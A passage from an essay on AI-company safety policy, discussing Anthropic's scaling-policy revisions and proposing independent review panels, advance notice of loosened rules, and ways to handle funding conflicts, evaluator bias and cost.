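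Critics naturally read the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. Williams and Freund also describe it that way in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

Karnofsky is right that a policy should be easier to change for good reasons than for bad ones, but Anthropic can't credibly judge the reasons by itself when it would benefit from the change. The first and third steps of the procedure help because the company would have stated in advance what evidence would justify a revision, and someone else would judge whether it had that evidence. Separating the finding from the decision might also relieve some of the pressure he describes, because an outside panel could find that a model had crossed a threshold without having to decide whether the company should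 pause.

Publishing the reason for each change partly answers the critics. A company could still give up a rule because of competition, but it could not call the change a clarification without contradicting its published reason. Karnofsky offers some evidence that publication affects behaviour. Anthropic published a report explaining its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and when staff consider weakening those safeguards, they often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

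A review procedure doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. As a partial solution, the company could promise to announce any loosening, including a change to the procedure itself, 90 days before it takes effect, while remaining free to tighten rules immediately. Employees, customers and legislators would then have time to object. The promise would be binding only if it were in a contract or law that someone else could enforce.

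A company can also avoid the problem by promising less. If Anthropic intended to pause only when its rivals did, it could have written that condition into the rule, as one critic suggested. That would have been a weaker commitment, but people could have relied on it. The review procedure probably would not have saved the commitment to pause, because Anthropic openly gave competition as a reason for dropping it, but the procedure would have given outsiders notice and a clearer record.

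### Where the procedure could fail

Publishing a full account of how a chatbot helped with a chemical weapon could help an attacker, and a company may also have trade secrets to protect. The panel can examine such evidence in private and publish the question it asked, the amount of uplift that would have mattered, the size of the study, its conclusion and any dissent. Readers would still have to trust the panel, but they would know much more than the public learned when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

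A trustworthy panel is hard to find. Karnofsky says that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could review the company's work. Government agencies are unlikely to want to judge individual companies in public. When he wrote, Anthropic had tried outside review only once, in a partial pilot that covered one of its four threat models. He also worries that a company has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, since it can't easily argue in public about private information.

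Splitting the work would ease the shortage. Statisticians and chemists with no connection to AI companies could judge the chemistry trial, and only the questions about the model would need AI specialists. The US National Academies' reviews of nutrition standards are a useful precedent. Government agencies pay for these reviews but can't choose the panel's members or approve drafts before publication.

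Even a well-staffed panel may be too slow. In the example, the new model arrived three months after the trial of the old one ended. If every release restored the full block until another trial finished, the block would be effectively permanent. Quick screening tests, like the one with 100 common errors, reduce this problem. If the new model does no better on the test than the old one, the old finding should carry over. But a screening test can miss new kinds of help, so the developer would have to accept some risk of error or some unnecessary blocking.

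Developer funding creates another conflict of interest. A company that wants to drop a rule can fund a small trial, find nothing and announce that the threat model has failed. A panel that approves the sample size in advance can prevent this, especially if the researchers must publish whatever they find. An even better arrangement would have several companies pay into a common fund and let the panel choose who runs each study. In 2006 the US Institute of Medicine proposed a similar partnership between government and industry to pay for studies of drugs already on the market.

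Researchers can also be biased towards finding danger. An evaluator whose grants depend on public concern about chemical weapons has a reason to design a trial that makes uplift look large, for instance by comparing people who use the chatbot with people who have no tools instead of with people who can search the internet. The panel should include both people who expect the threat to be real and people who doubt it, and it should approve the comparison group as well as the sample size.

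The full procedure is too expensive to use on every rule. The National Academies used to review their nutrition standards about every five years, but as government funding declined, they could review the standards for a particular nutrient only when sponsors came together to fund the work. A developer with dozens of safeguards could reserve laboratory trials for rules that block a lot of legitimate work or guard against very large harms. For a minor rule, a written reason, a named owner and an expiry date would often be enough.
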